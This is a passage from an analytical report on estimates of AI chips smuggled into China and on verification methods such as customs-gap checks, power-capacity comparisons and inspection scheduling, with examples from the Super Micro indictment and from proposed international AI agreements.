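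Epoch AI used two methods. To estimate how many chips left legitimate supply chains, it listed the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which totaled about 157,000 chips. It then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected cases. To estimate how many chips were on sale in China, it adapted CNAS's method and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000. Its combined estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute.

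Chip counts are lower than counts in H100-equivalents because many of the smuggled chips are more powerful than an H100. This table shows the chip counts and 90% intervals that Epoch AI reports. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended CNAS's 2024 estimate to 2025.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
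| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 chips is probably Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. The top of Epoch AI's range is about five times the bottom, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based these percentages partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling.

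The similar results are weaker confirmation than they look, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI's second method also builds on CNAS's work. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for over 80% of the chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations. If Megaspeed's 50,000 chips never left Southeast Asia, a possibility Epoch AI's model allows for, the list's chip total falls by about a third.

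But Grunewald cites a later article in The Information that reported, based on two people's accounts, that a single person helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That is more than the total on Epoch AI's list, though some chips may be counted in both.

Public records document far fewer chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It says this count almost certainly understates the true volume because it includes only chips named explicitly in documents.

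Customs data offer a check that does not depend on known cases. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the average price Megaspeed paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 Nvidia chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and the two countries may classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from.

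### Comparing sales with capacity

Investigators can also check whether a place could hold or produce what its owner declares. Suppose a good harvest yields 1,800 kilograms of unroasted coffee beans per hectare. A farmer with two hectares could then supply up to 3,600 kilograms, or 60 sacks. If the farmer sells 150 sacks, at least 90 probably came from somewhere else.

The check is weaker when the land could produce more than its owner sells. The twelve farms that supplied the importer in Hamburg together have at least 30 hectares of coffee, enough for 54,000 kilograms at that yield, but the importer bought 19,200. The cooperative could add over 30,000 kilograms from newly cleared land, and the total would still look plausible.

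For cattle, the calculation also has to include time. If a hectare of pasture supports 1.5 animals, a ranch with 100 hectares can keep 150 at a time. Selling 600 a year would be suspicious if each animal stayed a year, but possible if each stayed three months. A rancher who launders cattle could claim that the animals stayed only briefly, so a buyer would need to compare the sales with the dates on the transit permits.

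For AI chips, the equivalent of land is electrical power. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case did not name the Southeast Asian company that bought $2.5 billion of servers. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm, citing people familiar with the matter. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, and Bloomberg could not reach the company for comment. Alibaba denied any involvement.

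Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the others drew 700 watts each, the average was 850 watts, and the rough factor of 1.74 gives:

80,000 × 850 W × 1.74 = 118 megawatts

This agrees with Grunewald's estimate. Thailand has a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. If the total were 300, one little-known company would have needed almost 40% of it. Bloomberg found only one data centre that OBON had announced, a small one in Bangkok. The indictment alleges that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers.

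Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how fast sales to this customer were growing. According to the indictment, they audited the customer and paused shipments in October 2024, then paused them again briefly in April 2025. Before another review that August, one of the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in warehouses. Dummies may fool a visitor who counts boxes, but power bills could have exposed them because they don't use the ten kilowatts of electricity that a real server does.

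High-end Nvidia and AMD chips bound for Thailand need individual US licences, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026), so officials can now ask for this evidence before a sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse an application that does not identify enough electricity to run the chips.

Spare capacity is a weakness here too. A data centre with 40 megawatts of IT power, of which customers use only ten, could plausibly order another 24,000 H100s and send them all to China. Several buyers could also name the same building in separate applications, so officials would need to add up all the chips declared at each address, just as a coffee buyer would need to know what a farm sold to everyone else.

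### Moving chips between checks

If chip inspections are far apart, an owner can hide a violation completely by shipping servers to another country after one visit and bringing them back before the next. The building and its cooling equipment would look the same throughout. A forest clearing, by contrast, will still be there when the next satellite image is taken, although a long gap between images may make it hard to date.

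The acceptable gap between inspections depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. According to the superintelligence agreement, 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach its training limit of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days, 1,000 in about 12 days and 100 in about 117. This assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, two and a half times the speed assumed earlier for rented chips. Even at the slower speed, 1,000 chips would need only about a month, so a whole run could start and finish between annual inspections.

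More frequent checks help, especially if the owner cannot predict them. Suppose chips are away for 30 days in a year. One visit on a random day has an 8% chance of falling in that period. With twelve visits on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Weekly pings would go unanswered, or get replies too slow to confirm the location, at least four times in a row. The owner could say the chips were under repair, so an inspector would need to visit before they came back.

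Temporary moves are also expensive. Moving 10,000 chips means disconnecting 1,250 eight-chip servers, taking them across a border and reinstalling them, then doing the same in reverse. The chips earn nothing in the meantime. Most smugglers would probably prefer to move them once and leave them there. An annual check would reveal such a move, but it could be almost a year after the chips left.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating each chip once and then monitoring it continuously, for instance with security cameras. Under the superintelligence agreement, international inspectors would accompany major transfers of chips between sites. Camera recordings could give investigators something like the forest monitors' image archive, but only for buildings they already knew about, from the day the cameras were installed.
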